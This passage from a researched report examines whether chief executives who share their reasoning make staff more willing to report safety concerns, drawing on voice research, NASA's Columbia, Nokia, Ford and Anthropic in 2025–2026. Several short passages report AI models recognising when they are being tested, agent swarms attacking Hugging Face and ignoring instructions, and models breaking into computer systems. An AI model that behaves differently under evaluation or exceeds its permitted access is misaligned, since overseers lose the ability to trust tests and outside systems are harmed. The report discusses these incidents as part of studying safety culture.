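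The data are also open to serious question. Harvard dismissed Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, in May 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct. She denies falsifying data, and this paper is not among the four at the centre of the allegations. But Many Co-Authors, her collaborators' project to trace the origins of the data in their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all three experiments. The experiments also used few teams. The hiring experiment had nine or ten in each condition, and its test of whether the reminder changed the effect on correct answers fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). Until someone repeats the experiments independently, they deserve much less weight than the size of the effects suggests.

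Older studies also found that groups come up with fewer ideas when the leader states a conclusion early. Flowers (1977) tested Janis's theory of groupthink by training some leaders to state their preferred solution at the start and others to withhold theirs and invite discussion. Teams with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the facts available to them. Anderson and Balzer (1991) varied when the leader gave an opinion, and groups that heard it later came up with more alternatives. Both studies used small groups solving a problem together, so they too apply more to the release meeting than to the company-wide talk.

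### What is disclosed, and when

The studies agree better once they are sorted by what the leader did.

| What the leader did | Evidence | Timing | Could people answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared criticism of himself | Coutifaris and Grant | After receiving it, as a continuing habit | Yes, within his own team | Teams felt safer a year later |
| Asked for criticism | Coutifaris and Grant | Before hearing any | Yes, but leaders grew defensive or did nothing | No lasting effect |
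| Gave reasons and played down his rank | Edmondson | While the team was learning | Yes, during the work | Went with easier speaking up |
| Inspired people with a vision | Detert and Burris | In daily work | Not necessarily | No clear link after allowing for earlier voice |
| Listened and took ideas seriously | Detert and Burris | In daily work | Yes | Small link with more voice |
| Talked more than his share | Tost and colleagues | While the team pooled its information | Yes, in less time | Fewer facts shared, on doubtful data |
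| Stated a conclusion | Flowers; Anderson and Balzer | Before discussion | Yes | Fewer alternatives |

Admitting a fault seems to help, while announcing a conclusion before people have said what they know seems to do harm. The effect of explaining reasons is less clear, because none of these studies randomly varied whether a leader explained his reasons while keeping everything else the same. That missing evidence matters for judging Amodei's broadcasting, since he differs from an ordinary chief executive in how much of his reasoning he shares.

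Research on small groups suggests that a leader should speak last, but one who addresses the company every fortnight can't really do so. His talk explaining one release comes just before the discussion of the next, and by then staff can predict what he will think. He can still separate the decisions he has made from the questions he hasn't settled, and keep his opinion on the unsettled ones to himself until the people closest to them have written down theirs. Ruth's chief executive, for example, would explain why the release date matters but not yet mention that he finds the tests reassuring.

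Leaders' reasoning may help most when it responds to something an employee has raised. Rosen's *Encouraging Voice Over Time* reviews the limited research on what happens after employees speak up. They speak up more often if managers adopt their ideas and less often if managers reject them, and the drop after rejection is largest among people who plan to stay. But a considerate explanation of why a manager can't adopt an idea makes people feel safer about trying again. An engineer who suggests delaying a release and gets a careful explanation of why not may raise something else next month. If she had heard the same explanation from the stage before speaking up, she might have decided not to bother. This suggests that question time and Amodei's Slack channel may encourage speaking up more than the prepared part of the talk.

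### A candid chief executive and a closed manager

Suppose the chief executive of Ruth's lab does all this well, but her manager sighs at bad news and remembers who brought it. Whether the chief executive can make up for the manager depends partly on what stops people from speaking to each of them.

*Speaking up to higher-ups*, the study based on 89 interviews at a technology company, addresses this question better than any other. Detert and Treviño chose four units, in matched pairs that scored high and low on the company's survey about speaking up. When employees explained why they did or didn't speak, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. Senior leaders influenced employees through stories and policies, and also in person, because the leaders' work often brought them into contact with people far below them.

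Employees described speaking up to their immediate boss as futile about 1.8 times as often as they expressed fear, mostly because they thought the boss lacked the power to act. With higher leaders, fear was more common, and employees who thought speaking up was futile believed the leader wouldn't be interested. A candid chief executive can counter that belief by describing the monitor in detail, answering a question about it and having it repaired. He also has the power to fix problems that a sympathetic manager can't.

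Fear is harder to reduce. Much of it came from a lifelong habit of deference to authority, not from anything the leader had done, so a senior leader who behaved like an approachable supervisor would still have more trouble making people feel safe. By Amodei's count, a chief executive may be six levels away from an engineer, further than any of the higher leaders in Detert and Treviño's definition. Detert and Treviño also argue that a unit's climate depends most on whichever level can resolve its main uncertainties, which was the plant director in manufacturing and the divisional leader in research and development. In a lab, that might be the head of safety research for a doubtful test result, and the chief executive only for the release itself.

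*Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies that Morrison and See conducted with Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. People who felt they had little power were more likely to stay silent, but this effect was much weaker if they thought their supervisor was open to hearing from them. This is good news for labs with many junior staff, though Morrison and See did not examine whether a leader more distant than a supervisor could have the same effect.

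Other findings give reason for doubt. Morrison and her colleagues found that climates varied widely among groups of engineers under the same top managers. In the hospitals Edmondson studied, support from senior management was not associated with how well surgical teams adopted the new technique. She attributed this to the self-sufficiency of cardiac surgery departments. Lab teams are probably less self-sufficient, because many contribute to the same model. Still, Ruth sees her manager every day and he will write her performance review, so he may affect her willingness to speak more than senior leaders do.

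A chief executive's candour can probably compensate for a manager who is powerless or slow, because it gives staff someone else to go to. It is unlikely to compensate for a manager who punishes people, unless the chief executive also uses their power over that manager. Staff would learn more from seeing the chief executive pass over a bully for promotion than from hearing them praise openness.

A lab could check which teams gain most from the chief executive's talks. If the talks give staff a way around a closed manager, willingness to report should rise most in teams with closed managers. If staff need their manager's tolerance before they take up what the chief executive offers, it should rise most in teams whose managers are already open, and the talks would widen the gap between these teams and those with closed managers. No known study has looked at the two kinds of leader together.

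Detert and Treviño also found a drawback to hotlines, ombudsmen and official open doors. The more leaders relied on them, the less safe some employees felt, because needing such channels seemed to imply that speaking up was dangerous. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" Morrison's review adds that employees with better access to channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but became more selective, withholding anything that might upset the group's harmony. A chief executive who promotes the lab's reporting channel in a talk should therefore describe what it has achieved, since simply reminding staff that it exists may do little good.

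### Counting voice

Morrison's review covers hundreds of results, but she finds it "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders" because researchers have proposed so many ways that leadership might affect whether employees speak up, and so many conditions under which those effects occur. Advising chief executives to talk more, or less, based on this literature goes beyond what Morrison, its leading reviewer, thinks it can support.

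Measurement is part of the problem. In the larger of Detert and Burris's two studies, the same employees rated their manager and reported how much they spoke up, so cheerful people may have scored both highly. Supervisors' ratings have a different bias. Morrison reports that supervisors give high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when low-status employees do it more often. If Ruth had mentioned the monitor twice and a famous colleague once, a supervisor might remember only the colleague.

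Standard questionnaires also combine many kinds of speaking up that a safety team would want to separate. Someone who often suggests a better dashboard layout would score high on voice. Of all the studies here, only the murder mystery experiment counted how many facts known to one person reached the others, and it is one of the experiments whose data are in question. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) argues that the effect of voice on a unit depends on whether people speak to their peers or their superiors, and inside the unit or beyond it. A worry about the monitor could circulate in ten Slack notebooks without reaching anyone who can delay the release, and it would still look like healthy debate.

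People's reasons for staying silent can also vary by culture. Morrison describes a study of 33 countries in which people from more hierarchical cultures more often kept quiet out of resignation or to protect others, but not more often out of fear. AI labs recruit from all over the world, so a chief executive who keeps promising that nobody will suffer for speaking up may not persuade an employee who was never afraid and simply assumes that decisions belong to people above her.

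### Before the talk or after it

A lab could answer much of this question for itself in a few months by comparing concerns written just before a company-wide talk with concerns written just after it. Every engineer who works on testing or monitoring would spend fifteen minutes writing down anything that worries them about the next release. The lab would randomly assign whole teams to write before or after the talk, which makes it less likely that people in the two groups will compare notes. The groups would swap at the next talk, so that each team could be compared with itself.

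Two people who don't know which half each note came from would then sort the concerns. For each one, they would check the lab's records to see whether anyone with the authority to act had already heard of it, and note whether it concerned something the chief executive relied on in his talk. A simple count of concerns could be badly misleading, as some invented results show.

| Concerns raised | Written before the talk | Written after the talk |
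|---|---|---|
| Already known to leaders | 10 | 30 |
| New, about something the talk relied on | 20 | 35 |
| New, about anything else | 40 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 90 |

The talk increased the total number of concerns by 20, but leaders already knew about these, and they mostly repeat what the chief executive said. The number of new concerns is 60 in each column because two strong effects of the talk cancel out. Staff who heard the reasoning noticed 15 more weaknesses in it, but they also left out 15 concerns about matters the chief executive hadn't mentioned.

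The test needs a fairly large lab. Suppose 60 teams of eight engineers take part, and each person raises one new concern on average, with a standard deviation of about one. Team-mates know many of the same things, so their notes are not independent. If the correlation within teams is 0.1, the 480 engineers provide as much information as about 282 unrelated people (480 ÷ 1.7). With a single talk, the lab would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of a third in new concerns, but it could easily miss a fall of a tenth. Repeating the test over several talks would make smaller falls easier to detect.

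It would also let the lab study the neglected question of whether giving reasons makes a difference. Amodei covers three or four topics each time. A chief executive could choose at random which to explain in full and which only to summarise until the notes are in, as long as he doesn't hold back a known danger. If explanations protect against crowding out, the topics he explains should attract more new concerns than the others. Some weeks later, the lab should check how many of the concerns proved correct, because more concerns are no improvement if the extra ones are false alarms.

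Because the exercise asks people to write, it would show how the order of events affects those who have been asked, but little about who comes forward unprompted. Ruth would probably mention the missing records and perhaps her doubt about the test. She might leave out the form her manager signed unless she trusted the lab not to trace her handwriting or login, so an outside body should collect the notes and pass them on without names. Anything urgent, from either half, should go the same day to the people who can fix it. Teams that wrote before the talk should also be free to add to their notes afterwards. If the real results looked like the invented ones, the chief executive would then receive both the 15 concerns his talk would otherwise have crowded out and the weaknesses people noticed only after hearing it.

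## Does bad news reach leaders who make their goals plain? NASA, Nokia and Ford

Experiments on leaders seldom last long enough for anything to go badly wrong, so the best evidence on serious failures comes from large organisations where investigators or journalists later reconstructed what leaders told staff, what staff knew and where the information stopped. Three such organisations are NASA, which lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003; Nokia, which lost its lead in smartphones between 2005 and 2010; and Ford, which recovered from enormous losses after 2006. None of them closely resembles an AI lab, so any conclusion about labs drawn from these cases is an inference.

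Leaders at NASA, Nokia and Ford sent staff strong messages, but mostly about goals, whereas Amodei says he shares his reasoning. A leader who broadcasts a goal tells staff what to achieve and by when, while one who broadcasts reasoning also explains why it matters, how sure he is and what would change his mind. If Ruth's chief executive announced only that the lab will release its model on the 20th, he would be broadcasting a goal. If he added that the date depends on a working monitor, he would be broadcasting reasoning too.

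### A countdown at NASA

In 2001, the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress. It planned to do this by launching a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. The managers of the shuttle and station programmes briefed NASA's head every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with how many days they had to spare.

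Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure to meet the date, but staff disagreed, and the board concluded that staff were right. Everyone knew the goal, and many understood that politicians were watching, but some couldn't tell how much the date mattered. One employee said it seemed arbitrary, and another wondered whether missing it would mean "the end of NASA". The managers who first adopted the date had assumed they could delay the launch if circumstances warranted it. If NASA's leaders had mentioned this as often as they mentioned the date, engineers would have known that a safety problem was a good enough reason to delay the launch.

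Bad news about the schedule did reach the top. In December 2002, the programme managers told NASA's head that the launch would probably be one or two months late, although the target stayed the same. Leaders had asked every month how many spare days were left in the schedule, so they heard when there were none. They did not track safety margins as closely, although NASA had safety posters as well as the screensaver. SpaceRef published the argument that if leaders preach safety on "organizational bumper stickers" but constantly stress schedules and savings, workers soon realise what matters to them.

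### Three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam about the size of a large cooler broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day but couldn't see what damage it had done, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. That afternoon, before anyone had begun an analysis, shuttle managers indicated that they saw no safety issue.

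Over the next few days, three requests for pictures went up by different routes. The head of the group that reviewed the film asked a launch manager. A contractor whose staff were worried called the head of systems integration. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, e-mailed his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Two managers contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare.

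On 22 January, NASA asked the military for pictures and withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several senior colleagues whether anybody had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the team assessing the damage, and has since said she didn't know its members wanted pictures. On 21 January, she had told a meeting there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. The board later described a rescue that might have brought the crew home.

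The engineers had spoken up promptly. Their message reached people with the authority to act, but a manager who thought the matter was largely settled took it no further. Many of the people involved had taken part in a review a few months earlier that accepted foam strikes as a tolerable risk, so anyone who now called the strike dangerous would be contradicting that review. This looks like crowding out, though some engineers may have found the earlier reasoning convincing.

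The engineers became quieter only after the refusal. They heard that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", and when the board asked what this meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. Ruth would be in the same position if her lab refused to repeat its test for lying until she had proved that the model recognised the first test.

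Rocha wrote an e-mail to his managers in which he called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and cited the posters all around NASA that read "If it's not safe, say so". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day, a woman in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures through her own managers. Rocha declined because he believed the programme's managers would not change their minds without definitive data. A promise that nobody would punish him would not have addressed his deference to the chain of command or his belief that asking again was futile.

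The engineers' doubts faded as their findings were passed up to senior managers. At 7 a.m. on 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the damage assessment that they lined the hallway. The analysts stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had hit, and that it was hundreds of times larger than the debris on which engineers had tested their software. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later, a manager summarised this aloud for Ham's team without the analysts' charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when Ham asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, he agreed that it did. Nobody asked a technical question. A flight director had already e-mailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

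Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In its synopsis, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

Ham herself doubted NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after foam came off the tank the previous October. On 21 January, she e-mailed her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." Both of them had attended the review that accepted those reasons, and neither had objected. Her concern was mainly about justifying the next flight. But the engineers heard reassurance instead of these doubts. If she had told them what she told her boss, they would have known that the person in charge also distrusted the standard argument about foam, and they might have pressed harder for pictures.

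When NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures, he said he would defer to the shuttle managers. A separate safety office does little to help someone like Rocha if its staff leave the decision to the managers he is trying to persuade.

### Nokia's phones were never late in conversation

Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007. By 2010, its share had fallen to 34 per cent, and it still had no convincing rival to the iPhone. To find out why, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts for *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016). They asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, pressed them for concrete details and compared their accounts with internal documents and press reports.

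Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and it frightened them. One said his hair stood on end when he learned that Apple would use its computer operating system in the phone. The chief executive repeatedly told technical managers that Nokia needed touch screens. But the leaders passed on their deadlines without revealing how serious they thought the threat was. After Apple unveiled the phone, the chief executive said publicly that he had seen nothing that required Nokia to change its thinking.

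Nokia's top managers also concealed their doubts about the company's own software. One said he couldn't publicly admit that Symbian, the operating system on most Nokia smartphones, was no good, because he feared for sales and thought the organisation "had to have faith in it". Many middle managers did have faith in it, and considered the iPhone a bad phone because it lacked fast mobile data. People who asked critical questions were typically told to concentrate on carrying out the direction leaders had chosen.

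Nokia's middle managers knew that Symbian was antiquated and that they could not meet many of the deadlines. They were also afraid of their bosses. Interviewees recalled the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouting at people in front of their colleagues, and another executive pounding a table so hard that fruit flew off it. One manager wanted to say that a deadline was wildly optimistic, but his heart raced at the thought and he kept quiet. Another remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. Some units that expected to be late waited for another unit to admit a delay first, as the ten engineers in the threshold model waited for somebody else to speak.

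A top manager explained how this affected decisions. Phones came out a year or two late, but "they were never late in conversations", where they were always said to be a month or two from completion. An improvement that would take six months therefore never seemed worth starting, even though a phone that came out eighteen months late would have left time for three.

Nokia's leaders could not easily spot the false reports because they knew little about software. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Steve Jobs, who also frightened people at Apple but worked so closely on the iPhone that staff would have struggled to mislead him about it. A lab chief executive who has trained models may be similarly hard to fool about training, but probably won't have time to read the monitor's logs.

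Some people at Nokia did speak up. A senior software manager who resisted impossible demands said that top managers cut his responsibilities and trusted people who promised more. A wealthy, long-serving software leader had less to fear and told top managers exactly what he thought. A colleague said he ended up "completely sidelined", which would have encouraged few others to speak up.

Vuori and Huy tentatively suggest that middle managers would have communicated better if they had feared competitors more and their bosses less. This supports telling staff the full reasons for a deadline, but it may not apply to safety. The bad news at Nokia was that its software was falling behind, so anyone who feared Apple had reason to report it. If Ruth fears her lab's rival, she has a reason not to report the monitor, because that would delay the release.

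The study's account of fear is plausible but convenient, because it lets top managers blame the people who misled them and middle managers blame the people who scared them. Vuori and Huy sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers and particularly invited objections. Of the 37 who replied, 34 agreed, but the other 294 managers didn't reply. But some interviewees admitted to misleading their bosses, even though this reflected badly on them, and a 2007 news headline said that fear was driving Nokia staff to join unions. Vuori and Huy don't claim that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline.

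Leaders' fear does not have to last, either. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes how other groups at Nokia helped its leaders contain their first emotional reactions to difficult options while the company moved from phones to networks.

### A red chart at Ford

Ford was heading for a loss of $12.7 billion when it hired Alan Mulally from Boeing as chief executive in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Alan Mulally rescued Ford* (2012). He met weekly with his senior executives, who were supposed to mark their projects green, yellow or red. Week after week, they reported that all was well. Mulally told USA Today (2014) that he had responded, "Guys, we're losing billions."

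The best-known account of what followed is Mark Fields's, reported in *The “tipping point” in Ford’s turnaround* (Sellers, 2010). Fields, who ran Ford's business in the Americas, said that until then, "if you reported bad news, you were done". At a meeting in 2006, when every other chart was green, he showed a red one because the launch of a new car, the Edge, had a problem. "All the chairs moved away from me," he recalled. The room was silent until Mulally began to clap. USA Today adds that the problem was with the tailgate and that Mulally prodded the other executives, who started to offer suggestions.

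Ford's staff had already heard blunt talk about the crisis. According to Schoenberger, a trade journalist, Fields toured Ford's factories in the early months of 2006. He told workers to expect layoffs, said their pensions were at risk and argued that only drastic change could save the company. Senior executives presumably knew all this too, yet they were still showing green charts after Mulally arrived. They did not know how the new chief executive would treat the first person to show a red chart. Ford's experience suggests that candour about a company's troubles isn't enough to make people report their own problems.

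Mulally could be certain that a wall of green charts was wrong because Ford had lost $590 on every car it built in North America in 2005, according to Commoncog. Nokia's leaders, by contrast, saw strong sales until late in the decline, and NASA's managers could point to 112 flights on which foam had never destroyed a shuttle. A lab leader may also lack a clear sign of trouble. If all the safety reports at Ruth's lab are green, her chief executive has no quarterly loss to compare them with. He would have to look for trouble in other ways, perhaps by having auditors plant a harmless fault in the monitor and seeing whether news of it reached him.

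The story comes largely from people who admired Mulally or worked for him. Fields, who called the meeting a tipping point, told it at a gathering of chief executives while Mulally was still his boss. The fullest history, Bryce Hoffman's *American Icon*, drew on countless hours with Mulally and unprecedented access to Ford's executives, according to a description carried by the bookseller AHA-BUCH. Other coverage is less reverent. The Los Angeles Times, reviewing Hoffman's book, called Mulally one of the "most ruthless managers" in business, and Taylor and Ziegler (2014), in *Mulally’s Ford legacy*, told readers not to get too sentimental.

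Even if every detail of the story is true, the applause can explain only a small part of Ford's recovery. The company borrowed $23.5 billion to pay for its turnaround (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011), and Mulally built on a plan for cuts that Fields had drawn up before Mulally arrived.

Ford made Fields chief operating officer in 2012 and put him in charge of the weekly review (Fortune, 2012). Two years later, it chose him to succeed Mulally (Saporito, 2014, *New Ford CEO Mark Fields Knows The Car Business*). But people had long considered him a candidate for the top job, and the promotions came too late to explain why colleagues became more open in 2006. At that point, they had seen only that Fields showed a red chart, received applause and kept his job.

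### Goals, doubts and messengers

| | NASA | Nokia | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders broadcast | A date, with little about when they would accept a delay | Products and deadlines, without the full threat behind them | The company's crisis and the need for drastic change |
| Whether they admitted doubt | In a private e-mail, but not to the engineers | Rarely, for fear of harming sales and morale | Mulally openly disputed the good news |
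| What happened to early bearers of bad news | Managers turned down their request | Leaders cut their responsibilities or sidelined them | The chief executive applauded, and colleagues offered help |

Ford differs from the other two in every row, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. By Mulally's account, he had already told his executives that they were losing billions, but the charts turned red only when Fields took the risk. So Mulally's response to Fields probably did more than his earlier candour to persuade the others, though that candour may have helped persuade Fields.

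NASA's experience suggests that leaders can miss information even when they haven't frightened anyone. Ham didn't hear Rocha's concern because she asked who had a requirement for pictures, not who was worried, and she asked the wrong people. A lab leader might similarly ask whether anyone has proof that a model is unsafe, hear nothing from Ruth because she has only a suspicion, and approve the release.

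None of the three cases tests broadcasting as Amodei describes it. NASA and Nokia show some of the harm leaders can do by publicising a target while keeping their reasons or doubts to themselves, but they don't show that sharing those reasons would have prevented it.

### Why failures are poor evidence

People study NASA and Nokia because they failed, and Ford because it recovered. Selecting cases this way can make a harmless habit look dangerous. Suppose 40 of 50 organisations publicise their deadlines, and a tenth of those that do and a tenth of those that don't suffer a disaster. Investigators would then find publicised deadlines at four of the five organisations that had disasters, even though the publicity contributed to none of them.

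Hindsight also makes the important warning stand out. At the meeting on 21 January, Ham's team discussed a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and the shuttle's excess weight before it turned to the foam. But the engineers had good reason at the time to ask for a photograph. NASA had recorded four earlier flights on which foam came off the same part of the tank, and all four had landed safely. If one such loss in seven destroyed a shuttle, four safe landings in a row would still happen more than half the time. NASA had also been more cautious in 1988, when debris struck the shuttle Atlantis and mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia did not carry a robotic arm on its last flight.

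The pressure would have existed whatever leaders said. NASA had too few shuttles and a station crew approaching its 180-day limit in orbit, while Nokia was competing with Apple and had investors who expected good results every quarter. The board thought the Node 2 date might have subtly influenced how managers handled the foam, although Columbia wasn't flying to the station. To separate the effect of leaders' words from that of the deadline, researchers would need to compare teams facing the same deadline, some whose leaders announced only the date and others whose leaders also explained what would make them postpone it. They could then count how many teams in each group reported a problem while there was still time to fix it.

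## Does a leader who shares the worry hear more dissent? The record at Anthropic

Amodei talks publicly about his doubts, whereas NASA's shuttle managers and Nokia's executives kept their gravest ones from the people who most needed to hear them. In November 2025, he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). An employee who thinks AI could kill everyone, or that private companies shouldn't be building it, has little reason to fear that saying so would shock him.

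Several people at Anthropic said such things publicly in 2025 and 2026. What staff told their leaders in private matters more for safety reporting but is much harder to find out.

### Leaks, a letter and a dropped pledge

A message sent to thousands of employees is hard to keep private. In July 2025, WIRED published a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he expected dictators to profit from it. In March 2026, The Information published an angrier message from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which he attacked OpenAI and the Trump administration. He apologised for its tone. In *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026), his first interview after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he also apologised for how he had handled the crisis, though he still planned to challenge the label in court.

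Leaks give a leader good reason to write less, or to write with journalists in mind. Amodei has continued to share his reasoning with staff. He was still describing his Slack channel to Patel seven months after the first leak, and The Washington Post found him leading in the same way eight months after the second. But he may have become more guarded in what he says, and outsiders can't compare what he tells staff now with what he told them in 2025. The leaks may also have been a kind of dissent, if whoever sent the messages to reporters expected more from a news story than from a reply on Slack, though neither leaker has explained why they did it.

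Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, which Rogelberg quoted, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not name a faulty test or a particular decision. Rogelberg's article also quoted Amodei, the chief executive, on the commercial pressure Anthropic is under, so he and Sharma were describing much the same problem in the same month.

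Later that February, Anthropic announced the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, without the pledge on training. This should have been a good test of strategic dissent, since many people had joined because of promises like that one. Sharma's letter came out before the announcement, so it wasn't a response to it, though he may have known what was coming. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody resigned over the change. That could mean that staff agreed with it, disliked it but stayed, or argued about it in their Slack notebooks. The public would not have seen those arguments, even if 300 employees had objected and Amodei had answered every one.

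### Seven posts by Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

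He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If Amodei was trying to make everyone understand the danger, this is high praise for his communication. But the researcher left because that understanding had not changed what the company did.

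Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that their warnings are not a marketing stunt. If anything, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", according to the posts reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026).

The next day he gave an interview to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed at most ten weeks, and mentions critics who say six. Even in four months, he could have heard only eight or nine of Amodei's fortnightly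 talks. Coxon's resignation is therefore weak evidence about how years of such talks affect people, and he may have brought many of his worries from OpenAI.

Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. This is almost purely strategic dissent, since Coxon did not claim to have found a hidden defect or a breach.

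Coxon said that models know when researchers are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Ruth suspects that this happened in a single test and hesitates to tell her chief executive, but according to Coxon, people who work with models at the leading labs take it for granted. Those people could still fail to report that it had spoiled a particular result.

There seems to be no public record of whether Coxon raised his concerns inside Anthropic before he resigned. Neither Mills nor Nolan mentions a meeting, a memo or a report through a formal channel. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, so he did prepare to go public. A formal channel would probably have done little, because racing a rival doesn't breach Anthropic's scaling policy.

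### "Jacob is correct here"

Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger also said that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

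Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to paddo, a third researcher, Joe Benton, also called Coxon's account broadly accurate. In its official statement to CBS, Anthropic praised its own safeguards.

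Amodei then told CNN on 13 September, again according to paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The same day, he said in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long and that "We need to slow down." A day later, Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reported that he was uneasy about private firms controlling AI, though he preferred joint governance to control by government alone.

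By that weekend Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Paddo compares this with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's, and argues that Coxon's post drew more attention because current staff confirmed in their replies what Coxon said. The replies surely helped, but the public also had more reason to listen to Coxon than to Leike, because both companies' models had broken into real computer systems that summer.

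### A temporary ban or a slower pace

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, because Coxon wrote in his sixth post that a solution might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and in his last he asked researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions. He gave no details of how a ban would work.

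The day before the CNN interview, Amodei published an essay arguing for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps build the next generation of AI. Second, he was alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and thought that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators inside each company the same access as an employee, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

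| | Coxon's posts | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Self-improving AI that could kill everyone by 2030 | AI that speeds up its own development, and swarms of agents that ignore their instructions |
| Why labs carry on | Each believes that nobody else will act responsibly | Stopping would forgo AI's benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers |
| More capable models | A temporary ban may be necessary | Slower progress, without halting training |
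| Who should decide | Private companies should not decide alone | Anthropic acts first, then the industry with government support, then governments together |

They agree about the danger and disagree about whether to stop. Coxon wrote that the last stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as paddo quotes him. The mention of Slack is pointed, because Anthropic's chief executive uses it to explain his thinking to staff.

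The resignation probably didn't prompt Amodei's essay, which appeared four days later. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and a three-step plan with its own coordinated launch is unlikely to have taken shape in four days. An earlier protest had more time to influence him. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, Nolan reports. The essay takes a similar position, but only Amodei can say whether the letter persuaded him or he already agreed with it.

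In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also said the company would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how little this was. He assumed, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of models would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. In that case, the waiting periods would add at most 84 days.

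### Did candour make it safe to agree?

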